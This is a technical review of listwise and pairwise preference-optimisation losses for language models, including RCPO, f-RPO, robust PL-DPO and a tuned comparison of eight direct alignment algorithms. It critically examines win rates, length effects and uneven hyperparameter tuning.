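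*MallowsPO* reported that adding its dispersion weight to an existing method for training Llama 3 raised the length-controlled win rate by nearly two points. That weight goes inside DPO's sigmoid and leaves the logarithm in place, so it works like a different β for each prompt. The pairwise Mallows loss in RCPO also removes the logarithm, and its length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's. The dispersion weight may therefore be useful while the new loss shape is not. Training the RCPO loss with the same φ for every prompt would help to separate the two effects.

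### How much of the gain is length

The gap between the raw and length-controlled rates suggests how much a model benefits from long answers. For DPO, the raw rate is one point below the length-controlled rate, so the judge's preference for length gave it no advantage. For the Mallows top-two method, the raw rate is 11 points higher. The Mallows method beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw rate but only 0.7 on the length-controlled rate, so about 12 points of its gain are associated with longer answers.

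Extra responses in the training data can't be the only cause. The pairwise Mallows model was trained on the same best and worst responses as DPO, yet it gained 8.5 points in raw win rate and lost 1.9 points in length-controlled win rate. The new loss seems to have made the answers longer.

In one published example, which asks why turkey became the food of Thanksgiving, the Mallows model wrote about 390 words and the DPO model about 230. The longer answer adds a history of how the custom spread in the 18th and 19th centuries. But in another example, about Excel functions, DPO's answer is longer, and it wrongly suggests using an average to find a median. A few selected examples cannot show how the lengths differ across all 805 prompts.

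Some of the extra length may be useful. On a vocabulary question, the Mallows model also explained why the other options were wrong, which would help a student. The length correction could remove real advantages like this, and it may be unreliable for a model whose answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. The length-corrected gain of 0.7 points is therefore uncertain, but the raw gain of 12.8 points is much weaker evidence of better answers than it appears.

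SimPO, which uses only pairs, had the highest length-controlled rate of all the methods, 44.2%. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so longer responses get no advantage. Its 2.2-point lead over the Mallows top-two method is small compared with the likely sampling error.

### Arena-Hard and a second judge

The Arena-Hard scores from GPT-4.1-mini support Tang and Feng better. The Mallows top-two method won 37.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 35.0% to 39.4%. DPO won 32.6%, with an interval from 30.6% to 34.7%. The prompts are harder than AlpacaEval's, and the intervals do not overlap. However, these are raw win rates, so longer answers may have helped here too. The pairwise Mallows model accounts for 3.9 points of the 4.6-point gain over DPO, so the richer feedback again explains little of it.

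The lead disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge, so the gain on Arena-Hard depends on which model judges the answers. DPO scores 25.9% and the Mallows top-two method 25.8%. The Mallows model trained on pairs scores highest, at 27.4%. Both choice models score lower with single-best or top-two feedback than with pairs, but the differences are only one or two points and most of the intervals overlap, so they don't show that richer feedback is harmful.

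Tang and Feng conclude that RCPO "consistently outperforms competitive baselines". For Llama, they report that their best method beats IPO, the strongest method outside the RCPO framework and also a pairwise one, by 4.0 points on the length-controlled rate, 19.5 on the raw rate and 6.2 on Arena-Hard. They count DPO and SimPO as part of the framework because both can be derived from the multinomial logit. The comparison is accurate as stated, but readers deciding whether to replace DPO need the smaller margins over the methods inside the framework.

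On Gemma, DPO has a higher length-controlled win rate than the Mallows top-two method, 58.0% to 55.6%. The Mallows method leads on raw win rate, 59.8% to 56.1%, and on Arena-Hard, 60.9% to 59.9%. Its Arena-Hard lead is 1.6 points when GPT-5-mini is the judge. SimPO beat DPO under length control on Llama but trails it by 3.9 points on Gemma, so the order of the two pairwise methods also depends on the model.

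A later test by Haldar and colleagues supports the Mallows model over the multinomial logit. The Mallows model beat PL-DPO on all four language models they tested, but it trailed the best version of their own method on each.

### All pairs, longer rankings and training time

Tang and Feng also trained Llama with DPO on all ten pairs from each set of five responses, which did worse than training on only the best and worst. The length-controlled rate fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, the raw rate from 40.2% to 38.5%, and the Arena-Hard score from 32.6% to 29.6%. They take this as a reason to train on ranked choices directly instead of breaking them into pairs.

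The result conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' experiment on Mistral, where training on all pairs beat training on a single pair at every β tested. Overfitting may explain the conflict. Each response appears in four of the ten pairs, and the InstructGPT reward model overfitted when its developers scattered such pairs across the dataset. If the same thing happened here, keeping each prompt's pairs together might have prevented it, and the poor score would be due to how the method was run, not to pairwise losses in general.

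The training times suggest that the program processed the pairs separately. On a server with seven H100 GPUs, DPO on one pair took 1.5 hours, each method that used five responses took 3.5 hours, and DPO on all pairs took 11.5 hours. With ten separate pairs, the model processes 20 responses per prompt, although only five are different. Computing each response's probability once and reusing it would bring the training time for all pairs close to 3.5 hours.

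In tests of ranking depth and set size, using the top two of five responses gave the best AlpacaEval scores. Tang and Feng had expected such a limit, because a longer ranking contains more information but also more errors. The Mallows loss may add to the problem. With a full ranking of five, it compares only neighbouring responses, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and these are the pairs the reward model is most likely to put in the wrong order. The best depth could be different with a more accurate labeller or more varied responses.

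Tang and Feng also report that the Mallows top-two method needs only about 40% of the training data to match DPO trained on all of it. This saves sampling and labelling, because both methods start from five ranked responses per prompt. It saves much less in training, because five responses for 40% of the prompts is the same number as the two per prompt that DPO uses on the full data. Training the Mallows method on all the data takes 3.5 hours, so 40% would take 1.4 hours, almost exactly what DPO takes.

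## f-RPO: whether ranking answers better means writing better ones

In the RCPO experiments, telling the model which answer came second made little measurable difference. Statistical theory still gives a reason to prefer whole rankings to pairs, and Haldar and colleagues cited it when they introduced f-RPO in October 2026. They tested the method partly by how well the trained model ranks answers that other models wrote. Models trained with f-RPO rank these answers better than models trained with DPO, but nobody has compared the answers that the two kinds of model write in this setting. Among the methods tested on both ranking and writing, the one with the best ranking results does not produce the best answers.

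### How much information pairs lose

All-pairs training treats the pairs from a ranking as independent evidence, although one mistake can affect several of them. If a labeller ranks the worst of four responses first, all three comparisons involving that response are wrong.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that the Plackett-Luce loss estimates a reward function more efficiently than the all-pairs loss. Both estimates converge on the true rewards as the number of rankings grows, but the Plackett-Luce estimate has less random error in large samples. It was also more accurate in their simulations, by a wider margin with lists of nine than with lists of four.

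The theorem doesn't say how large the advantage is, but one can work it out for responses of equal quality. Compared with the Plackett-Luce loss, all-pairs training then extracts this share of the information in a ranking of K responses:

3K(K − 1) / (4(K + 1)(K − H))

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The share is 94% for four responses and 88% for nine. A single random pair from a ranking of four extracts only 26%. The theory is a strong argument for using more than one pair per prompt, but a much weaker one for replacing all the pairs with a listwise loss.

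The proof assumes the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that labellers' rankings vary as the Plackett-Luce model predicts. In most of the language-model experiments, a reward model ranked the responses by score. It would return the same order every time, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that good reward estimates don't guarantee good choices. In their four-option example, picking the option with the highest estimated reward gives, on average, a reward at least 0.1 below that of the best option, however much data there is. An option that rarely appears in the data can be overestimated badly enough to be picked.

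### From ranks to a divergence

f-RPO builds two distributions of responses from each ranking. To draw from the preferred distribution, one picks a rank at random, with high ranks more likely. To draw from the less preferred distribution, one then picks a response from below that rank, with distant ranks more likely. For five responses, the weights that Haldar and colleagues use give these shares:

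| Rank | Preferred (%) | Less preferred (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| 2 | 30 | 4 | +26 |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | +7 |
| 4 | 10 | 29 | −19 |
| 5 | 0 | 54 | −54 |

The loss estimates how far apart the two distributions are. It uses an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. Every f-divergence has a lower bound that depends on a scoring function, and the best scoring function makes the bound exact. f-RPO uses a transformed implicit reward as the scoring function, so training raises the bound. The two most successful versions use the reverse KL divergence and the total variation distance. If p_r and q_r are the shares in the table and s_r is the implicit reward of the response at rank r, their losses are

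reverse KL: Σ_r (p_r exp(−s_r) + q_r s_r)

total variation: −½ Σ_r (p_r − q_r) σ(s_r)

At the start of training, both losses push the responses in proportion to the last column of the table. The pushes, scaled so that the best response gets +1.00, are +1.00, +0.65, +0.18, −0.47 and −1.36. The pushes under PL-DPO are nearly the same, at +1.00, +0.69, +0.27, −0.35 and −1.60. The methods differ more as the implicit rewards move away from zero.

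The f-RPO loss is exactly a weighted sum of pairwise losses, although Haldar and colleagues argue that breaking a ranking into pairs discards its structure. Each draw selects one better and one worse response, and the loss has a separate term for each response. With two responses, f-RPO reduces to a pairwise method that the group published in 2025. With five, it sums that method's loss over all ten pairs, with weights that depend on the ranks. Any advantage over DPO must come from the shape of the loss or from these weights.

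The paper proves that the ideal implicit rewards follow the true order if the ratio of the preferred share to the less preferred share never rises down the ranking. In the table, the ratio falls from 7.5 at rank 2 to 1.5, 0.35 and 0. For the policy's probabilities to follow the order too, β must be small enough to overcome the reference model's preferences. If the better of two neighbouring responses has an ideal implicit reward higher by Δ, but the reference model gives the worse one a log-probability higher by b, then β must be at most Δ/b. With Δ at 1 and β at 0.1, as in the experiments, training can overcome a b of up to 10. The log-probabilities of responses of different lengths often differ by far more than that, because each extra token usually lowers the log-probability.

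The proof also assumes that the policy can reach the ideal implicit rewards exactly, although nothing guarantees that the resulting probabilities add up to one. The guarantee is weaker still for total variation, whose ideal rewards are infinitely high for responses that are more common in the preferred distribution and infinitely low for the others. The ideal policy would separate good responses from bad ones without ordering those within either group.

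### Rank correlation at equal training steps

Haldar and colleagues trained base models that had no instruction tuning. Five instruction-tuned generators answered each of about 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model from the RCPO experiments ranked the answers. Removing rankings with ties or small reward gaps left 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing.

For each test prompt, they ranked the five answers by the trained model's average log-probability per token. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the reward model's, averaged over five training runs, for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

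| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| PL-DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

All methods trained for the same number of steps, and the batch sizes suggest that they also used the same data. Each step used 16 rankings of five responses for the listwise methods and 160 pairs for DPO, which is the number of pairs in 16 such rankings. If the program processed each pair separately, DPO ran four times as many responses through the model.

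Every method also used the same learning rate and β, so some of the differences may arise because these settings suit some losses better than others.

PL-DPO's lead over DPO is only 0.005 to 0.013, and at 1.5B it is smaller than the variation between training runs. This fits the theory, in which all the pairs from a ranking of five carry 92% of the information that the Plackett-Luce loss extracts. f-RPO's lead over DPO is several times larger, but f-RPO is itself a sum of pairwise losses, so its lead is not evidence that a loss must treat the ranking as a whole. The paper also reports better ranking when training uses more responses per prompt, but this also adds data.

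A model could also improve its score on this test considerably just by learning to recognise weak answers, without learning to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. The weakest generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, came last in 80% of the rankings before filtering. A rule that always put that generator's answer last and ordered the rest at random would have a correlation of about 0.41, much higher than any of the trained 0.5B or 1.5B models achieved.

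### Better rankers and better writers

Haldar and colleagues tested the models' own answers on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge each model's answers against those of its untrained base version. The table compares these win rates with the rank correlation for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Rank correlation, Qwen 1.5B | Win rate, Qwen 1.5B (%) | Win rate, Gemma 2B (%) | Win rate, Llama 3B (%) | Win rate, Llama 8B (%) |
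|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-DPO | 0.047 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows (RCPO) | 0.039 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.154 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

On Qwen, both f-RPO versions rank and write answers better than the other two methods. The reverse KL version ranks answers better than the total variation version but writes worse ones, by 11 points. The total variation version also has the higher win rate on both Llama models, although in theory it only separates good answers from bad ones. A model may therefore not need to rank answers precisely to write good ones.

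The win rates don't show whether training on lists produces better answers than training on pairs, because neither the main table nor the appendix includes pairwise DPO. The judge's instructions said not to prefer an answer merely for being longer, but the paper reports no length-controlled win rates to check whether this worked.

A base model is also easy to beat. When asked which dog breed is smallest, the base Qwen model replied with an unrelated question. The PL-DPO model repeated the prompt, then repeated a single foreign token until it reached the length limit. Both f-RPO models named the Chihuahua. This is one of a few selected examples, but it suggests that much of the win rate depends on whether the model answers the question at all. On Llama 8B, PL-DPO's win rate of 48.6% is within one standard error of 50%, so training had no measurable benefit.

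f-RPO may win partly because it works like SFT. PL-DPO depends only on gaps between implicit rewards, which can widen even while good answers become less probable. Both f-RPO losses directly reward a higher probability for the best answers, which is especially useful for a base model that has never learned to answer questions. Training another copy with SFT on the top-ranked answers alone would test this explanation, but the paper has no such baseline.

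Other work also finds that ranking and writing don't always improve together. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that popular preference-tuned models usually ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly by their own probabilities. During training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model, then moved in opposite directions once it drifted too far. They also warn that rankings by average log-probability per token, the measure used in the f-RPO tests, may mean little in practice, because a model doesn't sample its answers from those averages.

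They found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking, even on its training data. Suppose the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability 20 higher than the better one, and β is 0.1. The policy gives the better response the higher probability only once the gap in implicit rewards exceeds 2. By then, the DPO loss for that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, and its gradient has shrunk to a quarter of its initial size. Training can therefore reduce the loss a great deal without changing which response is more probable under the policy.

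Lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots DPO loss against win rate for many possible policies in simulated settings, and some policies have both a lower loss and a lower win rate than others. The loss measures how well a policy predicts preferences between given responses, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy generates.

### Training on wrong rankings

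Haldar and colleagues discarded 41% of their complete rankings to avoid ties and near-ties, so their results don't show how f-RPO handles uncertain rankings. For PL-DPO, the effect of a ranking mistake depends on its position. At the start of training on four responses, swapping the top two changes the push on each by 0.33, swapping the middle two by 0.50, and swapping the bottom two by 1.00. The loss is thus most sensitive to the order of the two worst responses, and that order is often close to a guess. With all-pairs DPO, each of these swaps changes the push by the same amount.

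Wu and colleagues changed the PL-DPO loss to allow for wrong rankings. They assume that each observed ranking has a probability of up to ρ of being wrong, and prepare for the worst alternative:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × PL-DPO loss of the observed ranking + ρ × PL-DPO loss of the worst ranking

The worst ranking is the one with the highest loss under the current policy. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but the worst is always the reverse of the policy's current order, so the program only needs to sort the responses to find it. In the running example, the policy's order is y₂, y₁, y₃, so the worst ranking is y₃, y₁, y₂. Its loss is 2.28, compared with 1.57 for the observed ranking. With a ρ of 0.05, the robust loss is 1.60.

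The added term always pulls the implicit rewards closer together. With two responses and ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards give the observed order a probability of 95%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%. The method limits overconfidence, but it cannot identify which rankings are wrong. It also applies the same ρ to a near-tie and a clear win.

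Wu and colleagues prove that training can minimise this loss efficiently if the lists are fixed and the implicit rewards are linear in the model's parameters. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the remaining gap to the lowest possible loss, so halving the gap takes four times as many samples. If the policy generates its own lists during training, they prove only that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. Neither result shows that the trained model will rank or write better, and the first assumes a linearity that real language models don't have.

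The f-RPO paper tests the method by corrupting the training rankings of UltraFeedback's four responses. One corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and the other moves a lower-ranked response to first place. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, on clean test rankings. The robust loss uses a ρ of 0.05.

| Model and training rankings | DPO | PL-DPO | Robust PL-DPO |
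|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, near-ties swapped in all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, wrong first place in all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-8B, near-ties swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong first place in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping nearly tied responses does limited damage, but putting the wrong response first in every ranking ruins all three methods. PL-DPO then retains more of its performance than DPO, probably because the remaining responses are still in the right order. DPO trains only on the chosen and rejected responses, so PL-DPO again has more responses to learn from in this comparison.

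The robust loss helps most when every ranking puts the wrong answer first, but its benefit is sensitive to ρ. Raising ρ to 0.10 lowers τ from 0.146 to 0.076 on the 8B model, below ordinary PL-DPO. The loss therefore seems to work more by mildly restraining training than by modelling the ranking errors, since a larger ρ should help an error model when every ranking is wrong. Most of the smaller differences are also uncertain. For the 0.6B model with clean rankings and a ρ of 0.10, the paper gives a τ of 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another.

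In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained 8B model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Without the robust term, using four responses instead of two lowered the win rate from 25.0% to 23.8%. With a ρ of 0.05, using four raised it from 27.7% to 28.9%. The percentages fit a test set of 256 prompts, so each change amounts to only three prompts. When ρ was 0.10, the model trained on four responses agreed with the reward model's rankings more closely than any other, with a τ of 0.265, but its win rate was only 25.8%.

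## Eight preference methods tuned under one protocol

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned each of eight methods before comparing them, whereas the f-RPO experiments gave every method the same learning rate and β. The eight are DPO and seven published alternatives to it, all of which train on pairs of responses. The study tests whether claimed advances over DPO hold when every method receives similar tuning. It leaves out listwise losses, so it can't show whether lists are better than pairs.

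After tuning, DPO and the three other methods that compare the two responses in a pair scored similarly. The clearest difference appeared on an 8-billion-parameter model, where all four scored higher than the four methods that treat each response separately.

### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

All eight methods learn from the same data, a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. IPO uses the same log-ratio as DPO but pulls the difference towards a fixed target. ORPO's score is the log of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the response's average probability per token.

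The pointwise losses are ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. They push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down without comparing the two. ASFT is the simplest. The preference part of its original loss is

−log p_w − log(1 − p_l)

where p_w and p_l are the average probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. This is the standard loss for a classifier that labels each response as good or bad.

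Cal-DPO is a borderline case between pairwise and pointwise methods. Its loss includes a DPO-style comparison, plus two terms that pull the log-ratios towards fixed targets of 1/(2β) and −1/(2β). Its best β for the 8B model is 0.0003, which puts the targets at about 1,667 and −1,667. The gradients of those two terms are then thousands of times larger than the gradient of the comparison, so Cal-DPO is pointwise in practice.

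### How much the settings mattered

ORPO and ASFT originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages, as in DPO, and tested the change on Llama 3.1 8B. ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. DPO scored 23.4%. Separating the stages closed ORPO's gap of almost nine points with DPO without changing how ORPO compares responses.

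ASFT and ORPO had no β, so the team added one that multiplies the log-odds. A β of 1 gives the original preference loss. A smaller β lets training keep changing a response's odds after they have already moved a long way. In the main 8B experiment, tuning β raised ASFT's length-controlled win rate by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5. ASFT's gain was larger than the final 7.4-point gap between the best and worst of the eight methods. On a summarisation task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, to 87%.

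For the main chat experiments, the team trained Llama models with SFT on UltraChat and then with each method on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The hyperparameter search covered at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, but its size varied by method. On the 8B model, SimPO had seven combinations, DPO and IPO 18 each, and the pointwise methods between 24 and 36.

Methods with larger searches have an advantage here because the team selected settings by the same AlpacaEval scores it reported. If all settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of one point, the best of seven would score about 1.4 points too high on average, and the best of 36 about 2.1. The pointwise methods had the larger searches, so search size can't explain why they did worse. But on the 8B model, three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning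 rate tested, so an even lower one might have helped them.

Averaging each method's three best settings reduces the effect of a lucky run. ORPO's length-controlled rate then falls from 28.3% to 25.7%, below DPO's 26.2%. On the 8B model, every pairwise method still has a higher average than every pointwise one.

### Results on summaries and chat

The table gives each method's best score. For summaries, GPT-4o compared the model's output with the dataset's own summaries of 500 Reddit posts.

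| Method | Summaries, 3B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 3B, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 8B, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 8B, raw (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
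| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the methods fall within 2.4 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The task may be too easy to separate them, since nearly every summary they produce beats the one in the dataset.

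On chat benchmarks with the 3B model, the pairwise methods lead by an average of 1.5 points on raw AlpacaEval win rate and 1.4 on Arena-Hard. Their AlpacaEval lead is only 0.5 points under length control, and the two groups are level on MT-Bench.

The gap is much larger at 8B, where the pairwise methods lead by 7.4 points on the raw win rate, 5.1 on the length-controlled win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Length may account for part of the raw lead, but most of the lead remains after controlling for it.

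Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the lead with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and none produces a larger gap than the division into pairwise and pointwise. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can give. The pairwise methods took the top four places, which gives this p-value however small their lead is. The 3B model's raw win rates give the same p-value with a lead of 1.5 points. The p-value would also be misleading if the researchers had chosen the grouping based on the results.

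The paper concludes that after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. This is fair for the length-controlled win rates, where the best method leads DPO by 1.4 points. But DPO ranks last among the pairwise methods in all three 8B columns, and ORPO leads it by 4.9 points on the raw win rate. Some of that lead probably comes from longer answers, since length control reduces it so much.

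### Mathematics without a judge

The team repeated the comparison on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and averaged accuracy over six tests.

The paper also tests two other ways of scoring a response, one from AlphaPO and one based on the forward KL divergence. For each, it compares a model trained with a pairwise loss to one trained with a pointwise loss. These are the cleanest tests in the paper because only the form of the loss changes.

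| Loss | Average accuracy, 7B (%) | Average accuracy, 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Four main pairwise methods, mean | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| Four main pointwise methods, mean | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO score, pairwise | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| AlphaPO score, pointwise | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL score, pairwise | 26.7 | 28.4 |
| Forward-KL score, pointwise | 26.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version scores higher in every comparison in the table, and by more at 14B than at 7B. At 14B, the four main pairwise methods again rank highest of the eight. Their average lead of 1.5 points over the other four is small compared with the roughly seven to nine points that each of the eight methods gained over SFT. The lead comes mostly from harder problems. It is 3.8 points on the competition problems in MATH500 and close to zero on the school problems in GSM8K.

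Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters most and that the way of scoring a response is secondary. The forward-KL results don't fit this argument well, because at 14B the pairwise loss with that score reaches 28.4%, lower than all four main pointwise methods. The argument holds for the scores used by the eight main methods, but a poor score can reduce performance more than a pointwise loss does.

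Even these searches may have missed the best settings. At 14B, seven of the eight methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested.

### Do pointwise losses waste effort on the prompt?

LiPO's pointwise losses probably failed because they don't cancel the per-prompt constant in the reward. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose a related explanation for their own results. The responses to some prompts all score high and the responses to others all score low, and a pointwise loss uses part of the model's capacity to remove these differences.

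Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 2. A pairwise loss like DPO's pushes the two scores apart with equal force, +0.27 and −0.27. A pointwise classifier loss pushes them by +0.05 and −0.88, so it mainly lowers the score of the rejected response, which already ranks below the preferred one. If the scores were 0.5 and −0.5, the gap would be the same, but the pointwise pushes would balance at +0.38 and −0.38. The paper proves that the pushes on a prompt's responses always add up to zero for a pairwise loss but usually don't for a pointwise loss.

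This shows that pointwise losses create pressure to change the overall level of the scores, but not that changing it makes answers worse. To support the second claim, the team relies partly on a simulation with neural networks of one to eight hidden units. Each network receives a number for the prompt and a number for a response's quality, and learns to score the response. In one version, the team adds 0.9 to the quality of both responses for half the prompts.

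Pairwise and pointwise losses rank equally well without the added bias. With it, they perform similarly when the network has one unit, pairwise losses do better at three units, and the difference disappears above four. The team likens these three cases to the 3B chat model, the 8B chat model and the easy summarisation task.

The simulation favours pairwise losses by design. It gives the network a quality number, which a language model does not have. Under a pairwise loss, the network can rank every pair correctly by returning that number, whereas a pointwise loss also requires it to work out and subtract the bias.

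For the trained language models, the team measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The explanation predicts a higher share for pairwise methods. This was true on the 8B model, but the other two Llama experiments showed no consistent difference.

Another problem is that the simulation fixes β at 1, while the real experiments use small values. APO-Zero's best value on the 8B model was 0.003. At that value, if the preferred response has a log-ratio of −20 and the rejected one −60, APO-Zero pushes them in opposite directions with forces that differ by less than 1%. There is almost no pressure to shift both scores together unless the log-ratios reach the hundreds. The explanation may still be right, but it needs a test at realistic settings. It also predicts that the gap between the two kinds of loss should close again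 for a sufficiently large model, but the paper doesn't test one large enough.

DPO can lower a model's average reward when the model can't represent the correct scores. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most of the data compares the first response with the third, DPO raises the parameter, which makes the second response less likely even though it has the highest reward. If all three responses start out equally likely, raising the parameter to 0.5 lowers the average reward from 1.00 to 0.88.

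In the example, DPO would move the parameter in the right direction if the data contained each of the three comparisons equally often. Using all the pairs from a ranking can therefore prevent a mistake that a poor choice of pairs would cause, even without a listwise loss.

### Other controlled comparisons

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, five times each, and tested accuracy on GSM8K. None of the 19 was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, at 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. Only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

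This fits the finding that new losses add little, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, and a method with the same spread would have needed to beat DPO by about six points to pass the test. Because of a seeding error, each of 12 of the 20 methods also had the same final training loss in all five of its runs, so the measured variation may not reflect real differences between runs.

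Li did not tune the settings. SimPO's were especially unfavourable, with a β of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. To reach that margin, the preferred response has to be about 150 times as probable per token as the rejected one. The ratio of margin to β is 5, whereas the best ratio in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments was never above 0.8. Yet with the same settings SimPO had the highest accuracy on the 7B model, 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%, partly because its answers followed the required format more reliably. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but they used only one model size and so could not detect such a reversal between sizes, as Li points out.

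*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) derives SimPO and several other variants by replacing DPO's reference model with a different prior distribution over responses. This shared derivation is one reason to expect similar results from many of these losses. But some of the priors depend on the policy itself and change during training, and a framework this flexible can describe many losses without implying that they train equally good models.

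Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only β and the learning rate. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, an expected win rate of about 84% for the better model. The gain from SFT to DPO was 176 points, equivalent to a 73% win rate. The worst settings made the model worse than its SFT starting point.

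Good settings didn't transfer reliably across model sizes or datasets. The ranking of nine shared settings was similar for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and similar among the 4B, 8B and 14B models, but tended to reverse between these two groups. Changing the dataset mattered mainly for the larger models. At 0.6B the same settings were best on both datasets, but at 8B and 14B the settings that worked best on one dataset were the worst of the nine on the other, UltraFeedback. Choosing settings by the lowest validation loss didn't solve the problem, and for the smallest model it selected the worst setting for chat.

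### What an equal test of listwise losses would need

Moving from pairs to lists changes both the training data and the loss, so there is little reason to expect the same settings to work for both. LiPO and f-RPO still used shared settings, and the OPO experiments varied β but not the learning rate.

Uneven tuning is common in pairwise research too. *GAW-PO* (2026) fixes both β, at 0.1, and the learning rate for its DPO baseline. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) tunes its baselines unevenly, trying three values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of SimPO's two settings. The lowest β it tries for DPO is 0.01, but the best β for DPO on Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B model was 0.003. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searches more widely, trying seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 and then several learning rates for the two best.

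Sometimes a much higher β works better. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where the model judged its own answers, DPO's accuracy was 5.1% at the standard β of 0.1 and 13.6% at the best settings found, which included a β of 5, but it still scored below SFT. Published settings for other methods can also be unsuitable. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that ORPO's recommended learning rate badly damaged mathematical performance and a rate 16 times lower gave its best result.

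A fair listwise test would give each loss the same number of tuning trials and extend the search range whenever the best value fell at its edge. It would choose settings on one set of prompts, retrain the chosen versions with several random seeds, and report results on another set. The pairwise baseline would also need a search over which pairs to use. *Finding the Sweet Spot* built 21 pairwise datasets from seven selected responses per prompt, so one arbitrary pair does not represent pairwise training well.

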